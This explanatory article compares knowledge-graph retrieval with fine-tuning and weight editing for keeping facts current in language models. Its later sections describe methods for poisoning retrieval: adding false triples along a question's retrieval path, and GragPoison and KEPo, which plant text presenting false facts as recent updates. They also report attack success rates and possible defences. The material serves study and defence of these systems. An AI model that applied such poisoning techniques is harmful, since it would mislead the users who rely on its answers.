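These shares come from one system, tested mainly with Llama 2 7B, and a stronger model would probably change them. But Fu and colleagues attribute linking errors to ambiguous or incomplete lists of alternative names, so better linking also depends partly on the graph.

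**Missing triples.** A triple may be missing from the prompt because the retriever failed to return it, as often happened on GTSQA, or because nobody added it to the graph. If the graph lacks (Mara Voss, born in, Tarn), the path stops at Mara Voss and no retriever can complete it. The system should then report that it can't find the answer, but the model may guess or answer from its training. It might also answer no when asked whether Mara Voss was born in Tarn, although a triple missing from the graph shows only that nobody recorded the fact.

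Missing facts are harder to notice in lists. If the graph lacks the triple that places Hovd in Norland, a question about Norland's towns will return only Tarn, Elmsay and Brack, a list that looks complete. Most tests cannot detect this error because their answer keys come from the same graph, so the incomplete list would get full marks. WebQSP also excludes questions that Freebase could not answer, so high scores on it provide almost no evidence of how well a system handles an incomplete graph.

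Training a model to decline when evidence is missing can also make it decline answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer using retrieved material. Tuning a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 57.0% to 89.7%, but the tuned model attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones. Models without such tuning attempted at least 78.7%.

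**Irrelevant triples.** The prompt may contain both the right triples and others that lead to a country, such as the one that places Orvik Lab in Pell. A weak model may follow the wrong triple. On WebQSP, RoG and LightPROF both did worse with random paths than with no paths, but the newer GPT-5-mini handled unnecessary triples well on GTSQA.

**Ignored triples.** A model can also answer wrongly when the right facts are in its prompt. Llama 2 7B did so on more than a quarter of Jiang and colleagues' film questions, but GPT-4o-mini almost never did on GTSQA's candidate questions when it received exactly the right triples. This is probably the least common of the four failures for current models when the facts are true and the prompt is short.

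### Finding the fault

A developer can diagnose most retrieval failures from a log of the starting entity, the retrieved triples and the answer. For the Orvik question, the log would distinguish them as follows:

| Failure | What the log contains | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity link | Orvik Labs as the starting entity | Add alternative names or improve the linker |
| Triple missing from the graph | A path that stops at Mara Voss | Add the birthplace |
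| Triple missed by the retriever | The same path, although the birthplace is in the graph | Retrieve more triples or retrain the retriever |
| Model misled by irrelevant triples | All three triples, others about Pell, and a wrong answer | Retrieve fewer triples or use a stronger model |
| Model ignored the right triples | Only the three triples, and a wrong answer | Change the instructions or the model |

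Someone still has to notice a wrong answer before checking the log, and nothing in an incomplete list shows that items are missing. But each repair fixes an identifiable fault, and adding a missing triple does not change what the model has learned about Milan.

A trained model leaves no such record. When the adapter trained on ten facts answered "Alençon", nothing in its output connected the error to those facts. A developer who tested only the ten new facts would have seen a perfect score and missed that the model had lost 409 answers it used to get right every time.

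The developer can detect the damage only by testing the model on unrelated questions before and after training. The test set should include questions the model ought to decline and facts it knew less firmly, where the damage was greatest in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. It should exclude any known facts used in training. If the test reveals damage, removing a separately stored LoRA adapter restores the original model but also removes the new facts.

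## What it costs to add, change and delete facts

Suppose that Orvik Lab appoints a new director, Ilan Roe, who was born in Dorn, a town in Vestria. If the graph already contains Roe's birthplace and Dorn's country, an editor only has to replace one triple:

(Orvik Lab, director, Mara Voss) → (Orvik Lab, director, Ilan Roe)

The next time someone asks which country the lab's director was born in, the system follows the new triple to Ilan Roe, then to Dorn and Vestria. Nobody has to correct the old answer, "Norland", because the graph never stored it as an answer.

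A fine-tuned model may have learned "Norland" as the answer to that exact question. Its developer has to train it to name Ilan Roe as the director, and then either train it on every answer that depends on that fact or hope it can infer those answers.

Changing one triple can affect many training questions, because each path through it can become a question. If the triple links Orvik Lab to Ilan Roe, 50 other triples point to Orvik Lab (from its employees and papers, for example) and 20 start from Ilan Roe, then 50 + 20 = 70 two-hop paths pass through the changed triple and 50 × 20 = 1,000 three-hop paths have it in the middle. A program can find the affected questions by regenerating the training set from the new graph and comparing it with the old one, but the model still has to learn the new answers.

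### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these dependent changes ripple effects. They define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that a model implicitly has to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits to Wikidata facts and six kinds of test question. Applied to Orvik Lab, the tests would look like this:

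| Test | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which laboratory does Ilan Roe direct? | Orvik Lab |
| Compositionality I | Where was the director of Orvik Lab born? | Dorn |
| Compositionality II | Who directs the laboratory that employs Ada Finch? | Ilan Roe |
| Subject aliasing | Who directs the Orvik Laboratory? | Ilan Roe |
| Preservation | Who is the lab's other director, if it has two? | The same person as before |
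| Relation specificity | Where is Orvik Lab? | Pell, as before |

Graph retrieval gets most of these right without further work, but the entity linker has to recognize the lab's other names, and if the graph stores (Mara Voss, directs, Orvik Lab) as a separate triple, someone has to change that too.

### Editing the weights directly

Weight editing calculates a change to the weights for a particular fact, without the many training steps of fine-tuning. ROME, one of the best-known methods, treats a feed-forward matrix W as a lookup table. When the model reads "Orvik Lab", a vector k enters the matrix and a vector Wk comes out, which steers later layers towards "Mara Voss". ROME searches for an output v* that would make the model name Ilan Roe, and then changes W so that k produces v*. The smallest change that does this is

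W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

ROME's own formula also accounts for the inputs that W usually receives, so that the edit disturbs other facts less. The matrix added to W has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter. MEMIT extends the method to edit many facts at once.

The formula may also explain why edits have side effects. For another subject with vector k₂, the output moves by (v* − Wk) × (kᵀk₂)/(kᵀk), so an edit has more effect on subjects whose vectors are similar to k. Changing the director of Orvik Lab could disturb facts about Orvik Labs, the photographic company. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes side effects mainly to correlations between a model's internal representations.

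Cohen and colleagues compared ROME and other editing methods with a much simpler approach that leaves the weights unchanged and puts a sentence such as "Imagine that the director of Orvik Lab would have been Ilan Roe" before the question. They counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across the six tests, depending on the model and the facts. With LLaMA 7B and randomly chosen facts, ROME averaged 48.7% and the added sentence 82.5%.

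The test closest to the Orvik question is Compositionality I, which combines the new fact with one the model has already learned. On recent facts, LLaMA answered 47.8% of these questions correctly after a ROME edit and 74.8% with the new fact stated in its prompt. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of LLaMA's failures with each method. Wrong names or unrelated text made up 34.5% of the failures with ROME and 18% of those with the prompt. In most of the other prompt failures, the model declined to answer.

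Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ROME scored 53.8% for logical generalisation on random facts and 5.5% on facts about popular subjects, which have many more triples that could need changing. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a LoRA adapter for each change. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates success on dependent facts to gradient similarity, the degree to which training on each of two facts would push the weights in the same direction. If that is right, changing the director will also update the director's birthplace only when the model happens to store the two facts in compatible ways.

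RippleEdits makes one edit at a time, but a busy graph changes constantly. *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) cites earlier work in which models became unstable after about 1,000 edits with MEND and similar editing methods. Cohen and colleagues also tested MEND. The Wikidata changes that Thede and colleagues collected come to more than 3,000 a day, so an editor with a limit of 1,000 edits would reach it in a few hours.

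### Adding facts and changing them

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether commercial fine-tuning services could add and change facts. They trained three OpenAI models and two Google models on question-answer pairs, then asked about the same facts in other ways. The new facts came from September 2024 news and descriptions of invented people. The changed facts were updated medical guidelines and altered names in Scikit-learn, a programming library.

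Across all five models, average accuracy on the altered questions was 37% for new facts and 19% for changed ones. Both averages include Google's Gemini 1.5 models, which learned almost nothing except some of the medical updates. The OpenAI models alone averaged about 60% and 25%.

| Facts | GPT-4o mini, trained question | GPT-4o mini, altered question | Three OpenAI models, altered question |
|---|---|---|---|
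| News (new) | 100% | 98% | 73% |
| Invented people (new) | 100% | 89% | 48% |
| Medical guidelines (changed) | 96% | 54% | 40% |
| Code (changed) | 100% | 18% | 10% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that changing a fact is harder than adding one, because the model has to displace what it knew. Their tests don't isolate that cause, because the altered versions of the trained questions differed between news and code. For news, the altered question was a rewording, whereas for code it asked the model to write a working line using the new name. GPT-4o mini gave the new name every time when asked the trained question, so it had stored the change but had difficulty using it.

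One medical example is effectively a ripple effect. A guideline had raised the minimum age for routine vaccination of healthy adults against the respiratory virus RSV from 60 to 75. After training, GPT-4o correctly gave 75 as the threshold, but when asked about a healthy 72-year-old, it recommended vaccination because the patient was over 60.

Wu and colleagues used the services' default settings, and OpenAI had not disclosed how its service trained the models. All five models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what services can do in late 2026.

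### Adapters generated in one pass

Training an adapter takes many passes over the data. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, can produce one in a single pass. The language model processes a text, and the hypernetwork turns the model's internal vectors into the LoRA matrices A and B. The language model then uses this adapter to answer questions without the text.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train the hypernetwork to make the adapter act like the text it replaces. If c is the text, x a question, y an answer and H(c) the generated adapter, training reduces

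divergence between P(y | x, c; original weights) and P(y | x; original weights + H(c)).

They trained it on about 3.2 million texts, and it can then process a new text without further training. To record the new director, a developer would correct the text, generate another adapter and discard the old one.

Generating an adapter for Gemma 2 2B took less than a second, while training one separately on generated questions took more than 100 seconds. On SQuAD, a test of questions about short Wikipedia passages, the generated adapter reached 82.5% of the score the model got by reading the passage. It did about as well on one set of long documents but reached about half the reading score on two others.

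SHINE uses the same idea with a larger hypernetwork and Qwen3-8B. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, compared it with ordinary LoRA training on conversations about web passages:

| Method | F1 | Seconds to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 23.2 | 0 |
| Passage in the prompt | 69.4 | 0 |
| LoRA training | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| SHINE | 55.6 | 0.3 |

LoRA training can catch up with SHINE given more time. It reached 58.5 after 20 passes through ten practice conversations, but that took 187 seconds per text. SHINE's main advantage is therefore speed, though it first needs a one-time training run on 6 billion tokens.

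Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, tested the released Doc-to-LoRA hypernetworks as a way to store an assistant's notes about its users. Gemma had an F1 of 0.755 with an adapter generated from the passage and 0.882 with the passage in its prompt. On questions Gemma could answer with the passage in its prompt, 46% of its wrong answers with the adapter matched the answer to a different question about the same passage. The adapter had captured the passage's contents but did not reliably link each answer to its question.

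Accuracy fell sharply when Derehag added together the adapters for several documents. Generating a single adapter from all of a user's notes avoided this, and on a test of user preferences it did as well as supplying the notes as text (39.1% against 39.0%). In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that merging the hypernetwork's intermediate vectors before it turns them into an adapter works better than merging finished adapters.

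Fast updates do not solve the problem of dependent facts. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on two-hop questions that combined a fact already in the model's weights with an invented fact supplied in a SHINE adapter or the prompt.

| First fact | Second fact | Correct answer | Stopped at the middle entity |
|---|---|---|---|
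| Prompt | Original weights | 83.0% | 0.0% |
| Original weights | Prompt | 80.1% | 5.8% |
| Original weights | Adapter | 3.1% | 95.0% |
| Adapter | Original weights | 0.25% | 97.0% |

The last row corresponds to the Orvik case if the model already knows where Ilan Roe was born and the adapter supplies only the appointment. If asked for the new director's birthplace, the model would almost always answer "Ilan Roe" instead of naming a place. The model was instructed to give only the answer, so a model that writes out its reasoning might do better.

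Zheng and colleagues also gave the model three conflicting versions of a fact, one in its prompt, one in an adapter and one in its original weights. It followed the prompt 57% of the time, the adapter 27% and the original weights 9%. A developer who corrects the graph but leaves an old adapter in place should therefore expect some outdated answers, even when retrieval finds the right triple.

### When training pays for itself

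Retrieval adds a little computation to every question, while training takes a lot of computation once per update. The following calculation illustrates when the two totals are equal, for a model with N = 8 billion parameters.

Reading one token takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. If retrieval adds 300 tokens, or about 20 triples, to each question, the extra cost is

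300 × 2 × 8 billion = 4.8 × 10¹² operations.

LoRA training takes about 4N operations per token: 2N to process the text and another 2N to carry the error back through the frozen weights. Suppose the graph has 3,000 facts and the developer writes 11 examples of 40 tokens for each, then trains for ten passes. These are the numbers of facts, examples and passes in one of Pletenev and colleagues' largest experiments. The total is

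3,000 × 11 × 40 × 10 = 13.2 million tokens,

13.2 million × 4 × 8 billion ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Dividing the second amount of computation by the first gives about 88,000 questions. If people ask fewer than that between updates, retrieval takes less computation. An organisation that gets 1,000 questions a day would have to leave its facts unchanged for almost three months before fine-tuning took less.

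The model's size cancels out, leaving

break-even = 2 × training tokens / retrieved tokens per question.

The result is about 29 questions for every fact in the training set, and it moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| None | 88,000 |
| Training takes 6N operations per token | 132,000 |
| Retrieval adds 3,000 tokens, or about 200 triples | 8,800 |
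| One example per fact, with no paraphrases | 8,000 |
| Training on the changed fact alone | 29 |
| Training on the changed fact and 1,070 dependent questions | 2,900 |

The figure of 6N is the usual estimate for full fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues also use it for LoRA. It is probably too high there, because LoRA doesn't have to calculate updates for the frozen weights.

The last two rows probably understate how much training a small update needs, because they assume that training on the new director leaves the other 2,999 facts intact. Fine-tuning easily damages old knowledge, so a developer would probably have to train again on some of those facts or retrain on the full set.

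The calculation also omits generating the training examples and testing the result, and including them would raise the threshold. Testing for side effects with Pletenev and colleagues' 21,036 questions, using ten prompts each and 40 tokens per prompt, would mean reading about 8.4 million tokens, which would add 28,000 questions to the threshold. The calculation also omits the retriever. Including a system like ToG, which calls a language model repeatedly, would lower the threshold considerably.

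A hypernetwork would change the result far more. At 15 tokens each, 3,000 triples come to 45,000 tokens, and processing them once takes about as much compute as processing the retrieved text for 150 questions. But SHINE's standard version takes at most 1,150 tokens at a time, so the graph would need about 40 adapters, and the system would have to merge them or choose the right one for each question.

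### Deleting a fact

Deletion is easier to check in a graph than in a model. Suppose Mara Voss asks the graph's owner to remove her birthplace. An editor deletes (Mara Voss, born in, Tarn) and any reverse triple that lists her among the people born in Tarn, then confirms that the fact is gone by querying every triple that mentions her. The editor also has to clear the fact from search indexes, saved answers, backups and any documents that software used to build the graph, but can work through these one by one, even if the list is long.

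Deleting a triple from the graph does not affect what the language model learned before it had the graph. If a person's birthplace was in the original training text, the model may still give it from memory, so the owner should also ask the model for the birthplace without retrieval.

If a LoRA adapter holds the fact, the surest way to delete it and keep the others is to train a new adapter on the original model, using data without the birthplace. The developer must also remove any question that reveals the fact indirectly, such as the one whose answer is the country where Mara Voss was born. The developer can then check for the fact by searching the training data, which isn't possible with the weights.

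In the example above, deleting one triple this way means repeating all 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Splitting the facts among eight adapters would cut the computation to about an eighth, but the system would then have to select or merge adapters, which lowered accuracy in Back and colleagues' tests. Hypernetworks look most useful for deletion, because Charakorn and colleagues' method leaves the original model unchanged and can generate a replacement adapter from the remaining text in under a second.

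An alternative that needs less compute is unlearning, which trains the existing adapter further until it stops giving the answer. It is hard to tell whether this has removed the fact. A model that no longer completes "Mara Voss was born in" with "Tarn" may still answer "Tarn" when the prompt is worded differently, and may name her when asked who was born in Tarn. The fact may also appear only in repeated sampling, like the facts that Gekhman and colleagues classed as weakly known. A serious check would therefore test many wordings and both directions, sampling repeatedly.

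Even then, the developer needs to know how often a model would say "Tarn" by chance. The best comparison is an adapter trained on the same data without the fact:

P(Tarn | question; after unlearning) ≈ P(Tarn | question; never trained on the fact).

But training that second adapter takes as much compute as the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid, and once it exists, the developer might as well use it.

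## What false facts in the graph do to retrieval

Suppose someone adds a false triple, (Mara Voss, born in, Dorn), to the Orvik graph and leaves the true one in place. Dorn is in Vestria, so two paths now lead from Orvik Lab to a country, and both use exactly the relations the question needs. Even a perfect retriever will return both. The model has to choose between Norland and Vestria, and nothing in the triples shows which is right.

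The harm a false triple does depends largely on where it sits in the graph, which depends on how it got there. Random errors, such as typing mistakes, can fall anywhere, so most are irrelevant to any given question. Software that builds a graph from text makes more concentrated errors. If it confuses the photographic company Orvik Labs with the laboratory Orvik Lab, every fact about the company becomes a false fact about the laboratory. Someone who poisons a graph on purpose can put every false triple on the path that retrieval follows for a particular question.

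### Random damage and extraction errors

Sui, He and colleagues (2024) measured how much random damage a graph can take before it stops being useful (*Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*). Their questions, such as why Nixon resigned in 1974, need paragraph-length answers. For each question, they extracted a region of about 150 triples from DBpedia. They scored answers with FActScore, which splits each answer into claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. An undamaged graph raised GPT-4o's score from 55% to between 73% and 76%, depending on how the system selected the facts.

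In a variant called OKGQA-P, Sui and colleagues damaged a growing share of the triples. They deleted some, pointed others at the wrong entity, swapped the relations of two triples, or replaced a relation with a similar but wrong one. Once about 50% of the triples were damaged, retrieving single triples or paths gave worse answers than reasoning without a graph. Retrieving connected subgraphs was more robust at high levels of damage. When only the relations were wrong, the graph still helped with up to about 40% of the triples damaged.

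These thresholds probably overstate how robust graphs are for questions with short answers. A paragraph contains many claims, and one false triple may make only one of them wrong. The Orvik question has a single answer that depends on three triples. If 10% of triples were false, all three would be true only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. DBpedia's facts also come from Wikipedia, which FActScore checks answers against, so the comparison favours answers that use the graph.

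Extraction errors are harder to judge from this experiment. Of the four kinds of damage, a similar but wrong relation is the closest match, but Sui and colleagues damaged each triple independently. Software that confuses two entities produces many false triples around the same entity, all consistent with each other, so a model that looks for supporting facts would find plenty. Missing facts, the extraction failure that *RAG vs. GraphRAG* measured, at least create no false path.

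### Twenty triples among four thousand

*RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate poisoning on four retrieval systems. The attacker can read the graph and add triples to it but cannot change or delete any. The attacker knows the question but not the right answer, and cannot observe the retriever, the language model or the system's output. Every added triple uses entities and relations already in the graph, so none can be spotted by an unfamiliar name.

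Zhao and colleagues added up to 20 triples per question, four for each of five wrong answers. This was less than half a percent of the average number of triples in the regions of Freebase that the systems searched, which was 4,228 for WebQSP and 4,195 for CWQ. The added triples completed paths from the entity in the question to plausible wrong answers, such as other countries if the question asked for a country. For comparison, the researchers also added 20 random false triples about the same entity.

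These are the results on WebQSP, as percentages:

| System | F1, clean graph | F1, random triples | F1, attack | Exact match, clean | Exact match, attack | Hit rate, clean | Hit rate, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.34 | 67.38 | 38.06 | 45.76 | 8.85 | 85.87 | 75.61 |
| GCR | 71.07 | 70.11 | 63.94 | 44.29 | 34.52 | 89.80 | 85.75 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.94 | 66.06 | 50.22 | 51.29 | 27.52 | 80.28 | 75.98 |
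| G-Retriever | 52.39 | 52.20 | 46.31 | 31.88 | 25.86 | 72.36 | 67.38 |

The position of the false triples mattered far more than their number. Twenty random false triples lowered RoG's F1 by 3 points, while the attack's twenty well-placed ones lowered it by 32. The other systems lost less than 1 point to random triples and between 6 and 17 to the attack.

RoG's exact match fell by four fifths, but its hit rate fell by only about an eighth. On most questions, it still gave a right answer but added wrong ones. Its precision dropped from 74.0% to 34.2%, while its recall dropped only from 76.1% to 63.9%. One question was about the languages of the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, to a government post. Before the attack, RoG answered "Spanish". Afterwards, it listed Italian, German, French and Spanish, which still counts as a hit because the list includes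 Spanish.

How much this matters depends on how the answer is used. A person who knows something about Chile would probably notice that the list is wrong, but a program that uses only the top answer would not detect the error. Under attack, RoG's top answer was right for 48.5% of questions, down from 79.6%, and for 42.8% it was one the attacker had chosen. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the fall in exact match that the attack corrupted about 81% of the questions RoG had originally answered correctly, but this is true only by exact match, the strictest of the usual scores.

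On CWQ, F1 fell from 54.9 to 36.5 for RoG, from 52.3 to 46.9 for GCR and from 49.7 to 41.8 for SubgraphRAG. Random triples did more harm here, lowering RoG's score by 5 points. G-Retriever was too slow to test on CWQ.

The attack probably exaggerates RoG's weakness relative to the other systems. Zhao and colleagues used RoG's published planning model to choose the relations for their false paths, so the false triples lay where RoG would search. An attack built around SubgraphRAG's retriever might have hurt SubgraphRAG just as badly.

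The authors also suggest that G-Retriever may be harder to steer because it turns the retrieved subgraph into a vector. That seems unlikely, since Di Francesco and colleagues found that G-Retriever's vectors are nearly the same for every graph. The reason may instead be that its small subgraphs leave out many of the false triples.

Zhao and colleagues traced the failures of RoG and SubgraphRAG to retrieval. At least one false triple reached the language model for more than 90% of the questions, but the model did not always use it. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a false answer for only about half the questions where one had been retrieved. When a response did contain false answers, they usually made up a large part of it. Adding more than four triples per wrong answer did little further damage.

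The attack only adds triples, which makes it easier to detect than some alternatives. Zhao and colleagues chose this limit partly because, they say, graphs such as Wikidata require extra permissions to change or delete triples. But ordinary users can change most Wikidata statements, so an attacker could also replace the true triple and leave no competing path.

### Graph-trained models under attack

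Zhao and colleagues conclude that training a model on a graph improves its answers but tends to make the model easier to mislead with false triples. They tested this on WebQSP by keeping RoG's retrieved paths and changing only the model that reads them. The last three columns show the share of each score that the model lost under attack.

| Answering model | F1, clean | F1, attack | F1 lost | Hits@1 lost | Exact match lost |
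|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 41.0 | 22.8 | 44% | 44% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.2 | 32.0 | 41% | 15% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.5 | 36.2 | 36% | 44% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 39% | 47% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.7 | 33.0 | 43% | 44% | 72% |
| RoG's own model | 70.3 | 38.1 | 46% | 39% | 81% |

RoG's model lost the most F1 points, but it also started with the highest F1. As a share of its original F1, it lost only slightly more than Llama 2 7B Chat, a closely related model without the graph training. It lost a smaller share of its Hits@1 score than four of the five general models, and a smaller share of its exact match score than two of them. No general model had a higher F1 under attack, although DeepSeek V3 got slightly more answer sets exactly right.

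The evidence for the claim is therefore weak, and Zhao and colleagues describe the gaps in robustness as marginal. Changing the reader offered little protection. GPT-4 still lost more than a third of its F1 when given the same poisoned paths. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the much stronger readers of late 2026 could do better, particularly on well-known facts.

### When a model keeps what it already knew

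Language models can often answer WebQSP questions correctly without a graph, so they might detect a false triple. Dell'Oro (2026) tested this in a master's thesis, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, by replacing the right answers throughout each question's region of the graph. No true triple remained to compete with the false one, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' attack.

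Each of 1,462 questions had four altered versions. For most answers, a language model wrote the replacement names for three of them, one slightly different from the original, one very different and one comical. The fourth version replaced the name with eight random-looking characters. RoG and GCR then retrieved paths from the altered graph, and GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the answer.

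The table covers only questions that the model answered correctly without the graph and for which the system found a path to the altered answer. The remaining responses matched neither the altered answer nor the original.

| Altered answer | GCR, followed the graph | GCR, kept the true answer | RoG, followed the graph | RoG, kept the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different | 72% | 11% | 57% | 26% |
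| Very different | 59% | 13% | 46% | 24% |
| Comical | 69% | 12% | 50% | 31% |
| Random characters | 28% | 28% | 8% | 50% |

The model followed readable false answers about half to three quarters of the time. It followed strings of random characters much less often, but an attacker has no reason to use those. It followed comical answers about as often as slightly altered ones, so its errors did not depend simply on how far each answer was from the truth.

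The model's prior knowledge made surprisingly little difference to whether it followed the graph. With GCR and slightly altered answers, it followed the graph on 72% of the questions it had previously answered correctly and 67% of those it had got wrong. The true gap may be larger, because the answer key was unreliable. Dell'Oro checked 100 of the answers marked wrong and found that in 44 cases the answer was right or the key was incomplete or out of date.

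The full-size GPT-4.1 was no more resistant to readable false answers than the small model. It followed them 72% to 76% of the time with GCR and 49% to 53% with RoG. Dell'Oro tested it on only 86 questions, so these figures could easily be off by 10 points. It also accepted random characters more often than the small model did.

Dell'Oro's prompts told the models to follow the information they received, which probably raised all these figures. For comparison, the thesis cites ClashEval, an earlier test with altered documents, in which GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 31.3% of the time and GPT-3.5 62.6%. Telling the model to favour its own knowledge instead would not solve the problem, because the model should still follow the supplied information when Orvik Lab really has appointed a new director.

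GCR resisted false triples better than RoG in Zhao and colleagues' experiment but followed them more often than RoG in Dell'Oro's. The most likely reason is that the experiments differed in whether a true path was available. GCR picks out individual paths, so it can choose a true one over a false one when both exist. When only the false one exists, GCR delivers it more reliably than RoG does. Different prompts for the two systems could also explain some of the difference.

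### Poisoned documents and GraphRAG

An attacker can poison GraphRAG by adding text to its source documents, without editing any triples directly. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can add a limited amount of text but cannot read the other documents or the resulting graph. They began with PoisonedRAG, an attack other researchers had designed for ordinary text retrieval, and then built GragPoison, which exploits the graph. The table shows the percentage of attacked questions that received a wrong answer.

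| Question set | PoisonedRAG on text retrieval | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4 | 57.6 | 89.2 |
| Geography | 71.6 | 59.3 | 76.1 |
| Medicine | 69.5 | 58.9 | 75.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4 | 68.4 | 96.4 |

GraphRAG weakened the older attack in two ways. The model that extracts facts from the documents sometimes left out the false claim, especially when accurate text appeared next to it. Retrieval also favours well-connected entities, so an isolated false claim ranked low.

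GragPoison gets around both obstacles by targeting a relation that several questions share and surrounding the false version with supporting facts. Each false relation affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average when GPT-4o wrote the text. On the Orvik graph, a false director would corrupt the answers about the director's birthplace, career and publications through the same ripple effects that make a true update useful.

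The scores in the table count any wrong answer as a successful attack, including mistakes that GraphRAG would have made anyway. In a stricter test, Liang and colleagues counted only responses that gave the attacker's chosen answer. GragPoison still succeeded on 74% to 95% of questions, so ordinary mistakes explain little of its success.

The attack depends heavily on making false facts look like recent changes. Success fell by an average of 18 points when the added text did not present the false fact as newer than the true one. This weakness is hard to remove because a forged announcement that Ilan Roe has replaced Mara Voss can contain the same words as a genuine one, and a system that does not prefer newer facts will also miss real updates.

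*KEPo*, an attack that likewise presents false facts as the latest stage in a sequence of events, gives a broader picture. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, tested it on several systems and counted a success only when the response supported the attacker's answer. These are average success rates across three question sets, with the second column limited to questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack:

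| System | All questions | Previously correct questions |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, local search | 72.2% | 63.1% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 31.7% | 27.1% |
| LightRAG, local search | 65.3% | 60.6% |
| LightRAG, global search | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.7% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary text retrieval | 79.8% | 77.7% |

LightRAG and HippoRAG 2 are other systems that build graphs from text. Local search starts from particular entities and relations, so it suits a question like the Orvik one. Global search looks for the most relevant parts of the whole graph, which a few added documents rarely change much. All the graph systems were somewhat safer than ordinary text retrieval, but the advantage was modest for questions about specific facts.

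Changing the answering model hardly helped. Chen and colleagues ran LightRAG with Claude 4, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and a Gemini model, and the success rates on any one question set differed by less than 5 points. As with the thesis's two GPT-4.1 models, a newer or larger answering model did not reliably reject a plausible false fact.

### Checking triples before the model reads them

Retrievers select triples by relevance without checking whether they are true, so false triples get through. A false triple about Mara Voss's birthplace is as relevant to the Orvik question as the true one. Removing it would require a separate filter that estimates whether each triple is true.

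KoPA, which accepted 94% of true triples and about 39% of false ones on its Freebase test, gives a rough idea of what such a filter might achieve. Applied to an average WebQSP region with 4,228 true triples and 20 false ones, those rates would give

false triples remaining = 0.39 × 20 ≈ 8,

true triples removed = 0.06 × 4,228 ≈ 254.

The filter would stop 12 of the 20 false triples but discard 254 true ones. It would break about one in six correct three-hop paths (1 − 0.94³ = 17%), even if nobody had attacked the graph. An attacker who picks plausible answers might get more false triples past it. Because such a classifier learns what is typical of the existing graph, it could also reject surprising but true facts, such as a new director from an unexpected field.

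Simple rules would catch some false triples with less effort. A person has only one birthplace, so a second one should prompt a review. The same rule would not work for nationality, because people can have more than one. A false nationality was among the triples that misled RoG about Michelle Bachelet.

### Separate models for proposing and choosing

GCR lost only 10% of its F1 on WebQSP under attack, compared with 46% for RoG. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because GCR uses separate models to propose and choose answers, so an error in one does not necessarily cause an error in the other.

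Their own comparison of answering models casts doubt on this explanation. When GPT-3.5 answered from RoG's paths, a graph-trained model and a general one also split the work, yet F1 fell by 36%. GCR used GPT-3.5 too, so the difference must come from the input GPT-3.5 received. RoG passes on every path that fits its plan, including false ones, whereas GCR's first model can skip a path that leads to an unlikely entity.

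If so, developers should make the first model more selective, not just add a second one. This seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. On the clean graph, GCR's F1 was slightly higher than RoG's on WebQSP and about 2.5 points lower on CWQ. However, being more selective doesn't help when an attacker has replaced the true triple.

### Detecting conflicts with the model's own knowledge

TruthfulRAG looks for retrieved facts that disagree with what the model already believes. Liu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *TruthfulRAG*, extract triples from the retrieved text, connect them into paths, and measure how each path changes the model's uncertainty about its answer:

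ΔH = H(answer | question, path) − H(answer | question).

H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when one token has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over several. If ΔH for a path exceeds a set threshold, the system treats that path as a correction to outdated or mistaken information in the model. It then answers from the paths that exceed the threshold.

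With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy across four question sets was 68.6% with ordinary retrieval and 78.8% with TruthfulRAG. Most of this gain apparently came from converting the text into triples and finding the relevant paths. Without conflict detection, the system still averaged about 77.4%, and adding it improved accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 points, depending on the question set.

Liu and colleagues do not report how much computation their method needs, but its design implies a substantial amount. The model answers each question once without any path, once with each of up to ten paths and once more at the end, for up to 12 runs. Extracting the triples takes further calls.

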